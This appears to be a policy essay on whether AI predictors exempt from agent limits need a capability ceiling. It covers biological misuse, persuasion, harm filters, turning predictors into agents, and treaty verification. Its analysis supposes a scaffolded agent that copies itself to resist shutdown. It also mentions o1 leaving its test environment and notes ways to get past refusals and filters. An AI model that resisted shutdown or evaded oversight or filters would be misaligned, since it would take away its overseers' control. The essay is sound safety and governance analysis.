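Evidence of attempted misuse by experts is also beginning to appear. In September Anthropic described five cases from the previous nine months in which people had used its models for work that could support biological weapons, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with a model over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's filters blocked this person from using its stronger models, and the company estimated that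 the weaker ones gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. Although Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, its estimate supports the view that the model's capability determined how much a skilled user gained.

The people in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be sure that any of them intended harm. In 30 days, it found about 35 research efforts that might be cause for concern, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. If some of these people did mean harm, they were more like the ten scientists in the invented example than the 200 amateurs, because they started from a higher baseline and already had a laboratory.

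### Predictors that know only biology

Some of the systems that would qualify most easily for a non-agentic exemption already exist. A protein language model learns from many protein sequences to fill in missing parts, and it outputs probabilities. It has no tools and no instructions to pursue a goal. Related models trained on whole genomes also take no actions, but they can propose new sequences. In August, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that such models had helped compose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

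A fairly small biological model trained on good specialised data can be very useful, even though capability in other fields usually depends on enormous amounts of computation. A ceiling based on the largest general systems could therefore miss such models altogether. Their developers have usually tried a more selective approach, leaving data about dangerous viruses out of the training.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested data filtering by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Leaving viral proteins out made the models worse at predictions about viruses and barely affected their other predictions. As the models grew, those trained on filtered data gained only about 36 per cent of the usual improvement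 in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent of the improvement for other proteins. This suggests that a developer can make a predictor more capable in general while limiting its ability in one dangerous subject. Such a restriction would sacrifice much less capability than a general ceiling.

However, someone who had the model itself could restore the lost ability at modest cost by training it further on the missing data. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but Maiwald and colleagues do not claim that it is one now. They used one kind of model, trained each version once, and measured predictions, which are an uncertain guide to real harm. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also concluded from experiments on a genome model that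 leaving data out is not enough by itself.

Maiwald and colleagues therefore recommend controlling access to the models or to the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five levels according to how much it could add to a model's dangerous abilities. Results from the protein models give some support to controlling data, because the models needed data on a particular group of viruses to perform well on that group and did not readily generalise from others.

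Dangerous knowledge might be harder to keep out of Scientist AI. Its designers want it to find the causes behind everything in its data, and a system that does this well could infer some of what its developers had left out. Leaving out dangerous knowledge also conflicts with LawZero's own safeguards, because the copy of the system that filters out harmful answers has to recognise them. A predictor without any knowledge of dangerous viruses would judge questions about them poorly. A developer might need to keep a version with the full knowledge secure for use as the filter, and give the public one with less. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that could help, in which training confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model that developers can remove before release.

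### Persuasion

Agency makes more difference when the harm is changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After the debaters were coached against the AI that had beaten them, the gap was 4.1 points.

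The gap in persuasion between the AI and human debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. Normally, the AI sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

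In a separate experiment, the AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for conversations with the fundraisers. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

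The AI in these experiments was instructed to persuade and chose its own replies over several turns, so it had a goal even though it could act only through text. A strict predictor could not have taken its place. It could still help a propagandist, who might write a hundred leaflets and ask which was most likely to change a certain reader's mind, and a more capable predictor would choose better. But the experiments suggest that the AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume, and a system that only returns probabilities has neither in conversation, though an operator could pair it with an ordinary chatbot. An exemption without a capability ceiling therefore looks easier to defend for persuasion than for biology, as long as it does not cover that pairing.

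### LawZero's restrictions on use

To guard against misuse, LawZero proposes restricting access and using the safeguards from the previous section. The system would take only questions in factual form, which LawZero calls “fact mode”, take no questions about agents, and filter out harmful answers. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that the two limits on questions may be enough for a version open to the public.

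Limiting users to factual questions stops them from making the system play a character or continue someone else's document, which are familiar ways to get around a chatbot's refusals. But a person planning an attack may need only facts. The ban on questions about agents is also easy to get around, since the user could ask about the chemistry directly instead of asking what an expert chemist would do.

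Most of the protection therefore has to come from the harm filter. Suppose that one in every 100,000 people who ask a certain question about a disease means harm, and that the answer would give that person a one in ten chance of causing a disaster. The risk from one answer is then one in a million, so a filter that blocked answers with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm would let it through every time. Each risk estimate would be correct, but a million answers would lead to one disaster on average. To prevent this, the operator would have to set the limit for disasters of this size below one in a million, which would also block the answer for students and vaccine researchers.

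The filter would also have to estimate tiny risks accurately. The convergence result for the disinterested predictor has a tolerance, which was 0.1 in the earlier example. A risk limit of one in a million is 100,000 times smaller, and nobody has shown that a predictor's estimates would be reliable at that scale.

Restricting access makes filtering easier. If only one vetted researcher in ten million means harm, the risk per answer falls to one in a hundred million. The operator could then set the limit at one in ten million, so the system would refuse the public but answer the researchers. But vetting is imperfect. In Anthropic's cases, the users who worried the company were scientists, and some of them would presumably have passed a check on their profession.

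A dangerous project can also consist of questions that each look harmless. The laboratory predictor keeps no memory between queries, which protects against hidden goals, but a filter with the same limitation would judge each question separately and miss the pattern. Anthropic found the 35 research efforts by looking across a month of activity. An operator of Scientist AI would need similar records, which ordinary software could keep outside the predictor.

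Current filters are a discouraging precedent, although they belong to differently trained systems. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Filters also block harmless requests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses to 542 biology prompts written by experts, some hazardous and some benign. One Anthropic model's score for answering the benign ones was about 37 per cent before it jumped to about 57 in early November. LawZero may build a better filter, but it would have to block more hazardous requests while also answering more benign ones.

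### When restrictions can stand in for a ceiling

All these safeguards depend on the operator, the organisation that runs the system. They can work well while the operator holds the only copy and wants them to work. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind run similar programmes. A government could write such conditions into Rule A. It could also rely on measures unrelated to AI. The research organisation RAND recommends combining restricted access with screening of orders for precursor materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence, because it considers no single safeguard enough. Screening orders would hinder an attacker regardless of which system had supplied the knowledge. With a willing operator that holds the only copy, access controls could prevent much of the misuse that a ceiling would, while restricting honest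 users far less.

Theft undoes this arrangement. A trained system consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run it. The harm filter is separate software, and Bengio acknowledged to Wiblin that somebody could simply remove it. If the chance of theft were 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years would be about 18 per cent, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Better security can lower the annual chance, but a ceiling on capability would limit what the thief gets if security fails.

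A rival may not even need the weights. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* mentions a large covert effort to copy the abilities of one of Anthropic's models into another system. A predictor could be especially easy to copy this way, because each question and its probability can serve directly as a training example. The copy would lack the answers that the filter withheld, but its owner could train it further on the missing subjects, as Maiwald and colleagues did with their protein models. Blocking accounts is only a partial defence, since the operator of one network that Anthropic shut down returned under new identities, according to Business Standard.

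A state that builds its own predictor doesn't need to steal one, and it decides who counts as a vetted user and what the filter blocks. Bengio now considers catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power perhaps even more likely than loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid loss of control. He proposes a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and promise not to use it to dominate one another. That promise would be hard to verify, because a foreign government can't easily see how a ministry uses a predictor's answers. A capability ceiling would leave a hostile state with a weaker tool only if that state accepted the ceiling.

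Some developers choose to publish their predictors' weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the predictor without approval or logging and remove any filters. The help it can give is then limited mainly by what it learned in training, so a ceiling, at least on its knowledge of dangerous subjects, is hard to replace with another safeguard. Rule A could avoid part of the problem by covering only predictors whose developers keep the weights private. Without that condition, it would also cover specialised biological models, which, Maiwald and colleagues note, developers typically release openly.

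## How a predictor is turned into an agent, and how much capability carries over

Someone with a copy of a predictor's weights can question it without a filter. They can also use ordinary software to make it run a business or plan a break-in, one answer at a time. Bengio and colleagues pointed this out in 2025, and their description shows how little it takes to convert a predictor into an agent.

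### The loop

Suppose a shop owner wants software to sell 500 bicycles by the end of the month. The software describes the shop and the goal in a query to the predictor, which returns the probability that an expert sales manager would next take each of several actions, such as cutting the price, emailing past customers or buying advertising. The software carries out the most likely action, say emailing past customers, then waits a day and records that 30 bicycles sold. The next query contains the same goal, the actions so far and the new sales figure. The software repeats this until all the bicycles are sold.

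The predictor was intelligent from the start. The line that states the goal makes the system goal-directed, although the network is unchanged and the preference for selling bicycles exists only in the text of the query. The code that sends emails and changes prices gives the system affordances. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, each query goes to a fresh instance, and identical queries get the same answer. That design leaves out persistent state, which the growing record restores from outside, along with some knowledge of where the agent stands and what it has already tried.

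They add that a user could do this without meaning to. An owner might begin by reading every suggestion, then let the software send routine emails by itself, then let it change prices within limits. After a few such steps, the loop would be complete without anyone having decided to build an agent.

The software could also ask how likely the shop is to sell out if it takes a given action, instead of asking what a sales manager would do. That version would get past LawZero's ban on questions about agents. The wording also affects how capable the agent can become. Software that copies an expert's likely choice should perform at roughly the expert's level, though it could exceed that level because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a system that imitates people can draw on nearly everything they have written, search faster than they can and run many copies at once. Software that picks the action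 with the best forecast isn't tied to an expert's level, and its choices are as good as the forecasts.

Accurate forecasts do not make this agent safe. Suppose one possible action is to copy its software to a second server, so that it keeps running if the owner switches off the first. Software that keeps running sells more bicycles, so an accurate predictor would give that action a slightly higher chance of success, and the agent might choose it. The agent would then resist shutdown, although the owner never asked for that and the predictor has no preference about it. Bengio and colleagues warn that selecting high-probability plans might mimic reward maximisation and could bring back the instrumental goals that worry them in ordinary agents, such as self-preservation, which help with almost any other goal. Their remedy is the guardrail, which helps only if the person running the loop leaves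 it switched on.

A rule against the loop itself would be hard to write, because good science uses it too. Bengio and colleagues propose a research cycle in which the system forms theories from data, proposes experiments likely to distinguish between the theories, and receives the results as new data. Human scientists can perform the experiments. If a robotic laboratory performed them instead and nobody reviewed the proposed experiments, the cycle would have the same structure as the bicycle software, with information as its goal instead of sales. A ban on feeding results back into the predictor would also ban much of the work the exemption is supposed to protect.

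### Scaffolding compared with retraining

Unlike the loop, retraining changes the predictor's weights. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a system attempt many tasks, rewards the attempts that succeed and adjusts the weights so that the system does more of what worked. Companies commonly use this method, with human ratings as the reward, to turn language models into assistants. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a model trained only on human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that developers can "easily" give it goals through scaffolding, tuning or reinforcement learning.

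Retraining weakens the safety argument far more than scaffolding does. Running a predictor in a loop doesn't change what it learned in disinterested training, and its goals are written in text that people can read. Bengio and colleagues rely on this when they answer the objection that a competitive AI has to be active. They would let the scaffolding search the web or query databases, provided that the results enter the predictor only as information for the current query and don't train it to steer the world. If a developer instead trains the predictor on the outcomes of its own actions, it may acquire goals that aren't written down anywhere. That training contains the signal they wanted to exclude, and they say that their analysis no longer applies.

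Scaffolding is also much cheaper to set up. It needs some programming and access to the predictor's answers, whereas retraining needs the weights, a good deal of hardware and people who know how to use it. However, a scaffolded agent may cost more to run. In an example with invented prices, the scaffolded agent needs 1,500 queries at one cent each to finish a task, or $15. Retraining costs $1.5 million and produces an agent that finishes the same task in 50 queries, or 50 cents. Retraining then saves $14.50 per task and pays for itself after about 103,000 tasks.

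A company with a million customers would retrain the predictor, while someone planning a single attack would use the loop and pay $15 plus the cost of the programming. Retraining should usually cost a small fraction of what the original training did, because the network already has the relevant knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring missing knowledge to their protein models had a modest cost, and teaching a network to use knowledge it already has may well be cheaper. But no one has tried such retraining on a predictor trained as LawZero proposes.

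### Searching for a plan

A language model can write out its own next action, but a strict predictor only rates claims it is given, so the software around it has to produce possible actions and search among them. Turning a strict predictor into an agent could therefore take a lot of resources.

Suppose the agent must choose among 10 actions at each of 6 steps, which gives 10⁶, or 1,000,000, possible sequences to assess. A proposer, a separate program that narrows each choice to the 3 most promising actions, reduces the number of sequences to 3⁶, or 729. At one query per sequence and one second per query, the full search takes about eleven and a half days and the narrowed search takes about twelve minutes.

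On these figures, a strict predictor is a poor basis for an agent by itself, but with a proposer it can be turned into one with few resources. The predictor checks the proposer's suggestions, so the proposer does not have to be trustworthy, and an ordinary language model might do the job. LawZero's full design already includes a generator that produces candidates for the estimator to judge. An exemption for the whole system would therefore cover both parts a planner needs.

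These figures are misleading in several respects, the simplest being that they omit the queries used to propose actions. If the software uses the predictor to rate all ten actions at every point it reaches, it visits 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 points and sends 3,640 queries. Adding the 729 queries for the complete sequences brings the total to 4,369, which is still about 230 times fewer than a million.

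A proposer can also discard the best action. If it keeps the best action nine times in ten, the probability that it keeps the best sequence through all six steps is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. A proposer that uses little compute saves time but sometimes loses the best plan, and how much this matters depends on whether the second-best plan is good enough.

Real tasks are also much longer. Fifty steps with three options each give about 7 × 10²³ sequences, too many for any computer to assess one by one. But an agent seldom needs a complete plan in advance. It can choose one action, see what happens and choose again, as the bicycle software does. Rating ten actions at each of six steps this way takes 60 queries, compared with a million to check every possible plan before starting. A reasonably good agent may need only a tiny fraction of that million.

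A wider search is more likely to pick a sequence that the predictor overrates. If the predictor badly overrates one worthless sequence in every ten thousand, a search of a million sequences would put about a hundred of these near the top of the list, and the software would probably pick one. A search of 729 sequences would have about a 7 per cent chance of including even one. A converter with a large budget therefore can't make up for a poor predictor simply by searching more, which is one reason to expect the predictor's accuracy to determine much of the agent's ability.

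### How far the predictor's ability sets the agent's

Small differences in accuracy become large over a long task. An agent that must get fifty steps right and cannot recover from a mistake finishes about one task in 200 if it chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent it finishes 61 per cent of tasks, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 95 per cent. A regulator who looked only at single answers would see a modest improvement between the last two predictors, even though an agent made from the better one would finish far more tasks.

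Real agents do recover from mistakes, and good scaffolding helps them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 60 per cent on a test with simple scaffolding and 95 per cent with better scaffolding. A tester who used only the simple scaffolding would miss more than a third of the score the model could reach. A predictor might gain more from better scaffolding than a system trained to carry out tasks, because it starts with no memory. It might also gain less, because it has had no practice in using one.

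Some of the gain from scaffolding seems to come from simple procedures. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) studied changes to the software around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in game environments. One change encouraged Codex to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. The controlling program then reminded it of the goal and suggested rereading the description of the environment. Another change had the software decide when to restart a game, using a rule already in Codex's instructions. Neither change gave the agent new facts about the game. The study suggests that the changes helped because prescribing a useful procedure can work better than leaving the agent to devise one. However, tutorials that let the agents practise the rules of a maze lowered their later scores, for both versions built on GPT-5.5 and at both effort settings.

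In research tasks, scaffolding can also change what an agent attempts. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested agents on choosing training data for other models. Given an open-ended prompt, the agents ran experiments and improved their scores, but tended to settle for small adjustments. They explored more widely when scaffolds required them to write down an observation and a hypothesis before each attempt, or to adapt a method from earlier research. The agents still had to decide which failure to tackle and how, so the ideas had to come from the model.

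Search can make an agent more capable than its predictor alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, combined a neural network with a search through possible moves and was far stronger than the network alone. But the rules of Go determine exactly what position follows each move. A sales agent has no such rules and must rely on the predictor to forecast the effect of a price cut, so the predictor's errors carry through the whole search. Outside games and mathematics, then, scaffolding probably does more to bring out a predictor's existing ability than to create new ability. This is an inference from systems trained to act, since LawZero has not yet reported a trained predictor that could be used to test it.

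The same caution applies to safety tests. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers cannot safely infer how an agent will behave from the answers of the model inside it. The agent receives different inputs, produces different outputs, interacts with its surroundings and processes information differently. The inference holds only if none of these differences matters. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and the question as open. If the paper is right, an inspector could find nothing wrong with the laboratory predictor's answers and still learn little about an agent built from it.

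### The older debate about tool AI

People were arguing about turning predictors into agents long before language models became useful. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the research group that later became MIRI for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take the route, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes this example at length and then argues against it.

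In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then displays the result in a usable form, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate these steps in nearly all modern software. He also thought that a very intelligent tool would be extraordinarily useful, far safer than an agent, and perhaps even able to help people work out how to build a safe agent. But steps that are so easy to separate are also easy to join. In 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, asked Karnofsky whether it would not be rather trivial to extend the tool into an agent.

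Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute, conceded that it had not clearly answered the point about tools in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher there, then wrote a reply. He classed Karnofsky's tool as a planning oracle, a system that answers questions about what to do, and argued that it would have safety problems of its own. A driver choosing a route cares about a few features, such as time and distance. But a plan to end a famine would affect prices, farms, governments and much else, and the program could display only some of those effects. To choose which ones to show, it would need information about what people care about, and providing that is much of the problem the tool was supposed to avoid.

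Yudkowsky's objection applies to Scientist AI in a weaker form, because LawZero's estimator does not write a summary of a plan and a user can ask it about each effect separately. But the user must still think of the effects to ask about, and somebody running the loop automatically may ask only about the goal.

Gwern accepts that tools are possible but argues, partly on economic grounds, that they will lose out to agents. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. As the software improves, the person becomes the main cause of delay and eventually of error. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from mistakes by the opposing human.

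*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also claims that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to compute will learn more from the same resources. A clinical trial that may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Gwern adds a short proof. An agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it compares the best possible systems, so it does not show that the agents available in a given year will predict better than that year's predictors.

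Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffolding gather information for the predictor, which would give the predictor some of the advantages Gwern describes. The scaffolding would then have tools and a procedure for choosing among them, so the complete system would be a little more like an agent than the predictor alone. A legislator who wants predictors to remain competitive may have to accept that the systems built around them will steadily become more like agents.

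It is harder to say where most of an agent's intelligence comes from. If it comes from learning to predict a large body of existing data, with training to act added later, then a strong predictor already contains most of a strong agent. Converting it would be cheap and would lose little capability, so Rule A would allow companies to do the most expensive part of building a forbidden agent. If Gwern is right that acting makes a system much more intelligent, a converted predictor would be noticeably weaker than an agent trained to act from early on, and the conversion would matter less. But the predictor's owner would then have a stronger reason to retrain it to act. The success of large language models, which companies train first on text and only later on tasks, supports the first view, though reinforcement learning has become a larger part of their training.

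*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which left its test environment to repair a broken test. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, so the example is weak evidence about a predictor whose training never rewards results. The page's other point, that companies build agents because customers want them, applies to any predictor a company owns.

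A predictor's own answers might also encourage its owner to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines somebody asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most powerful thing its owner has, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. The tool could recommend this without any wish to become an agent, because the advice could be accurate. An owner who asked the laboratory predictor whether the bicycles would sell faster with the predictor in charge might well receive a high probability.

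### Custody or a ceiling

An outsider who can reach the predictor only through its operator faces some obstacles. The predictor's lack of memory is a weak one, because the outsider's own software can store the record and paste it into every query. The limits on questions are stronger, although the bicycle example shows a way around the ban on questions about agents. The operator can also watch for unusual use, and will notice a user who sends 4,369 queries to plan six steps but not one who sends 60 over a month. It can look for queries that each repeat the last one with a new result added, but a chemist working through a set of experiments would produce the same pattern.

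As further precautions, Bengio and colleagues suggest that queries could leave out any mention of the AI itself, or could stipulate an imagined world in which its answers have no effect. These precautions are meant to guard against a hidden agent inside the network, which might otherwise work out its situation from the wording of a question. They would do little to stop a user who wanted to build an agent, because the user's software would keep track of the situation and could leave out the stipulation.

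None of these protections is part of the weights, so someone who stole the weights would not face them, and an operator could remove them at any time. An operator might do so to save the wages of the people who carry out the predictor's advice. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails attached, could be a good starting point for building safer agents. They also list hostile actors converting a non-agentic AI as a possible source of a rogue superintelligence, and they say that regulations and treaties can reduce this risk but cannot remove it.

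Aguirre's definition of a passive system also considers what the system could become with a modest modification, and putting a loop around a predictor is a modest modification by any ordinary reading. A strong general predictor would therefore probably fail Aguirre's test, even though it is non-agentic under LawZero's definition because of its low affordances and low goal-directedness. If Rule A used Aguirre's wording, it would exclude most of the systems it was written to permit, and would in effect limit capability without specifying a level.

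*llms as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that it is dangerous to let predictors improve while agents do not. If planning tools become very good before agents arrive, the agents will be dangerous from their first day, because they can use the tools. The post tentatively concludes that people should speed up research on agents and slow down the planning tools, so that influential agents appear while the tools are still fairly weak. Since then OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and few regulators would now want to speed agents up. But the post is right about the danger. Under Rule A the law would hold agents back while predictors kept improving, so the difference between the strongest legal agent and the strongest agent somebody could make from a legal predictor would grow every year. Rule B would limit that difference.

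The ease of turning a predictor into an agent is a weak argument for a capability ceiling as long as a trustworthy operator holds the only copy. The operator can refuse suspicious queries, and the limits on agents would already forbid the converted system with or without a ceiling. An on-site inspector, a physical barrier between the predictor and any outside network, and records of every query could tighten custody further, and would also limit what the operator's own staff could do.

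The argument for limiting capability becomes strong once copies exist elsewhere or the operator wants an agent, because the predictor's ability is then the main remaining limit on what the agent can do. This may be tolerable for a predictor of moderate ability, since the converted agent would be no more dangerous than those criminals can already obtain, and keeping the predictor secure would be enough. But if the predictor is better than any team of human experts, a single theft would give an agent of that strength to someone who had agreed to no rules. The time conversion takes also matters between rival states, since one could convert a lawful predictor before the others noticed.

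The ease of converting predictors into agents is therefore a reason to cap their capability at the level where one converted copy could escape human correction, and to guard predictors below that level more tightly. Nobody yet knows precisely where that level is. A developer could help to locate it by building an agent loop around its own predictor under secure conditions, with the best scaffolding available, and measuring what the agent can do. If the agent proved dangerous, that would be a reason not to let any copy of the predictor leave the building, and possibly not to train a stronger one.

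## Whether other parties could trust an exemption without a ceiling

A rival government can't test a developer's predictor and may never see the developer's own test results. Suppose the United States and China agree to build no agents above a certain capability level but set no limit on predictors. Each would know that the other has predictors it could convert into agents, and would have to judge whether it could act in time if that happened.

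### The credibility condition

Conversion time is the time a party needs to turn a permitted predictor into a forbidden agent. The agreement is credible if

conversion time > detection time + response time.

Detection time runs from the start of a breach until the other parties are sure enough to act. Response time is how long they then need to stop the agent or offset the advantage it gives. If the two together are longer than the time needed to get the forbidden agent running, it will be running before their response takes effect.

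Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors take 8 weeks to find a breach and governments take another 4 weeks to respond. An uncapped predictor already has the ability the forbidden agent needs, and the scaffolding is simple, so a violator can convert it in 4 weeks and have the agent 8 weeks before the response is complete. A capped predictor would need about 39 more weeks of training before it could support such an agent, so the response would be complete about 27 weeks before then.

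In the uncapped case, responding takes 4 weeks by itself, so the condition fails even if inspectors find the breach on the day it begins. Better monitoring would help only if the parties could also respond faster. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one way to do this in a proposed deal between the United States and China. Each side would hold kill switches for the other's new computing hardware, or each would put new data centres in third countries, where the other could destroy them without starting a world war. A switch that worked within a day would leave inspectors almost the whole 4 weeks to find a breach. But running a finished predictor takes far fewer chips than training one, so a violator might keep its agent running on older machines that have no switch.

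The result with a ceiling depends on the extra training taking 9 months. A violator with four times as many chips could finish it in under 10 weeks, and the condition would fail. Better methods would also shorten the training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the 39 weeks would shrink to 13 after one year and to less than 12 about a month later. A ceiling would therefore secure the condition for long only if the parties also limited chips and research, or lowered the ceiling as methods improved.

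The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used a similar rule for decades to check that countries do not divert material from civil nuclear plants to weapons. As *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains, the agency wants its detection time to correspond roughly to the time a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. The agency assumes that the state already has the facilities, has tested the process with substitute materials, and has built the non-nuclear parts. The equivalent assumption for AI is that a rival has already written its scaffolding and tried it on a weak, lawful system. Conversion time then covers only the remaining work, which might take days for an uncapped predictor. The credibility condition is stricter than the IAEA's rule, which leaves no time for a response, and critics doubt that the agency meets even its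 own standard.

### How much monitoring would deter a breach

Nobody knows in advance how long detection will take, so a violator gambles that inspectors will be slow. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this gamble for two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI. In Gan's example a country receives 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other does not answer. If inspectors find the breach in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the violator gets 1.0. When the probability of timely detection is p, a breach is worth

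1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p),

which equals the 2.5 from complying when p is about 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter a breach without being sure of finding it.

However, neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At Gan's prices, that buys inspectors who would take 18 months on average to uncover a breach. Their chance of success reaches 32 per cent after 6.9 months, so the agreement works only if conversion takes at least 6.9 months longer than the response. The capped predictor meets this condition, since conversion takes 9 months and the response takes 4 weeks, a difference of about 8 months. A breach using the uncapped predictor would be complete before anyone could respond, so no amount of monitoring could deter it.

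Gan's model uses illustrative payoffs and doesn't include a predictor exemption. Deterrence may also give less protection than governments want. In the model, with only enough monitoring to deter, a country that breaches anyway succeeds about two times in three. To cut that to one time in ten over 8 months, inspectors would have to uncover a breach in three and a half months on average. In the example, this would cost each country about five times what it gains from the agreement.

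Gan also finds that the available time shrinks during a pause, because countries continue to install chips and a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The country that is behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, although neither has advanced in the meantime. Monitoring stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, or after 11 if responding takes two months. Under Rule A, both the predictors and the chips would be improving, so conversion time would probably shrink faster than in Gan's pause.

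In this model, countries have the least time to react to a violation when their capabilities are equal, as they would be if every leading country trained predictors up to the same ceiling. When the country behind has as much computing power as the leader, it can close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. When there is no gap, any secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead. The agreement can then survive only if a small lead is not decisive, which is a reason to set the ceiling well below the level at which a converted predictor becomes dangerous.

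### What inspectors could see

If a cap covers every kind of system, a very large training run is itself evidence of a breach. Under Rule A, the same run may be lawful, so inspectors have to work out what kind of system it is producing.

Some proposed methods suit the stricter regime better. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes limiting the flow of data between groups of chips. This would obstruct large training runs, which need the groups to exchange results constantly, but still let people use existing models, because answering queries needs little exchange. But Rule A permits large training runs for predictors, so the limit would obstruct lawful work. It also wouldn't stop someone from breaching the rule by building an agent from a finished predictor, because the agent only needs the predictor to answer queries.

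In another method, the owner of the chips declares what work the chips did, and inspectors repeat a sample of it elsewhere to see whether the results match. This could help under Rule A, because it might reveal whether a training run had rewarded a system for its effects on the world. It would not show what happened to a predictor's answers after they left the data centre, when software on an ordinary computer could turn them into actions. Scher says research on all these methods is at an early stage.

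Scher and colleagues also argue for stopping early because controls on running AI systems are more invasive than controls on training them. Governments would need both once a system existed that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. The group's draft treaty concentrates on training because they hope to halt development before that point. An uncapped exemption would let companies build a predictor that became such a system as soon as someone added scaffolding.

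A government also has to worry about projects its rival never declares. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring declared organisations and chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), some mechanisms would take so long to develop that governments may not have them ready if they start only after a disaster. Both works concern limits on AI development in general. With an exemption, governments would also have to tell lawful projects from unlawful ones.

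Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the most dangerous research. That is few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and for whistleblowers to matter. A leading researcher still doing frontier research would stand out if all of it were illegal, but if frontier predictors were legal, the researcher could claim to be working on those, and the claim might be true. Scher already regards verifying research limits as a weak point of MIRI's plan, and an exemption would make it weaker.

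### Predictors as a hedge

A government that distrusts its rival can protect itself without breaking any rule. If the rival could convert its predictor into an agent in 4 weeks, the obvious precaution is to own a predictor that is at least as good. The rival then builds a better one. Both can end up training the strongest predictors the agreement allows even if neither intends a breach, and Rule A sets no limit on how capable those predictors may be.

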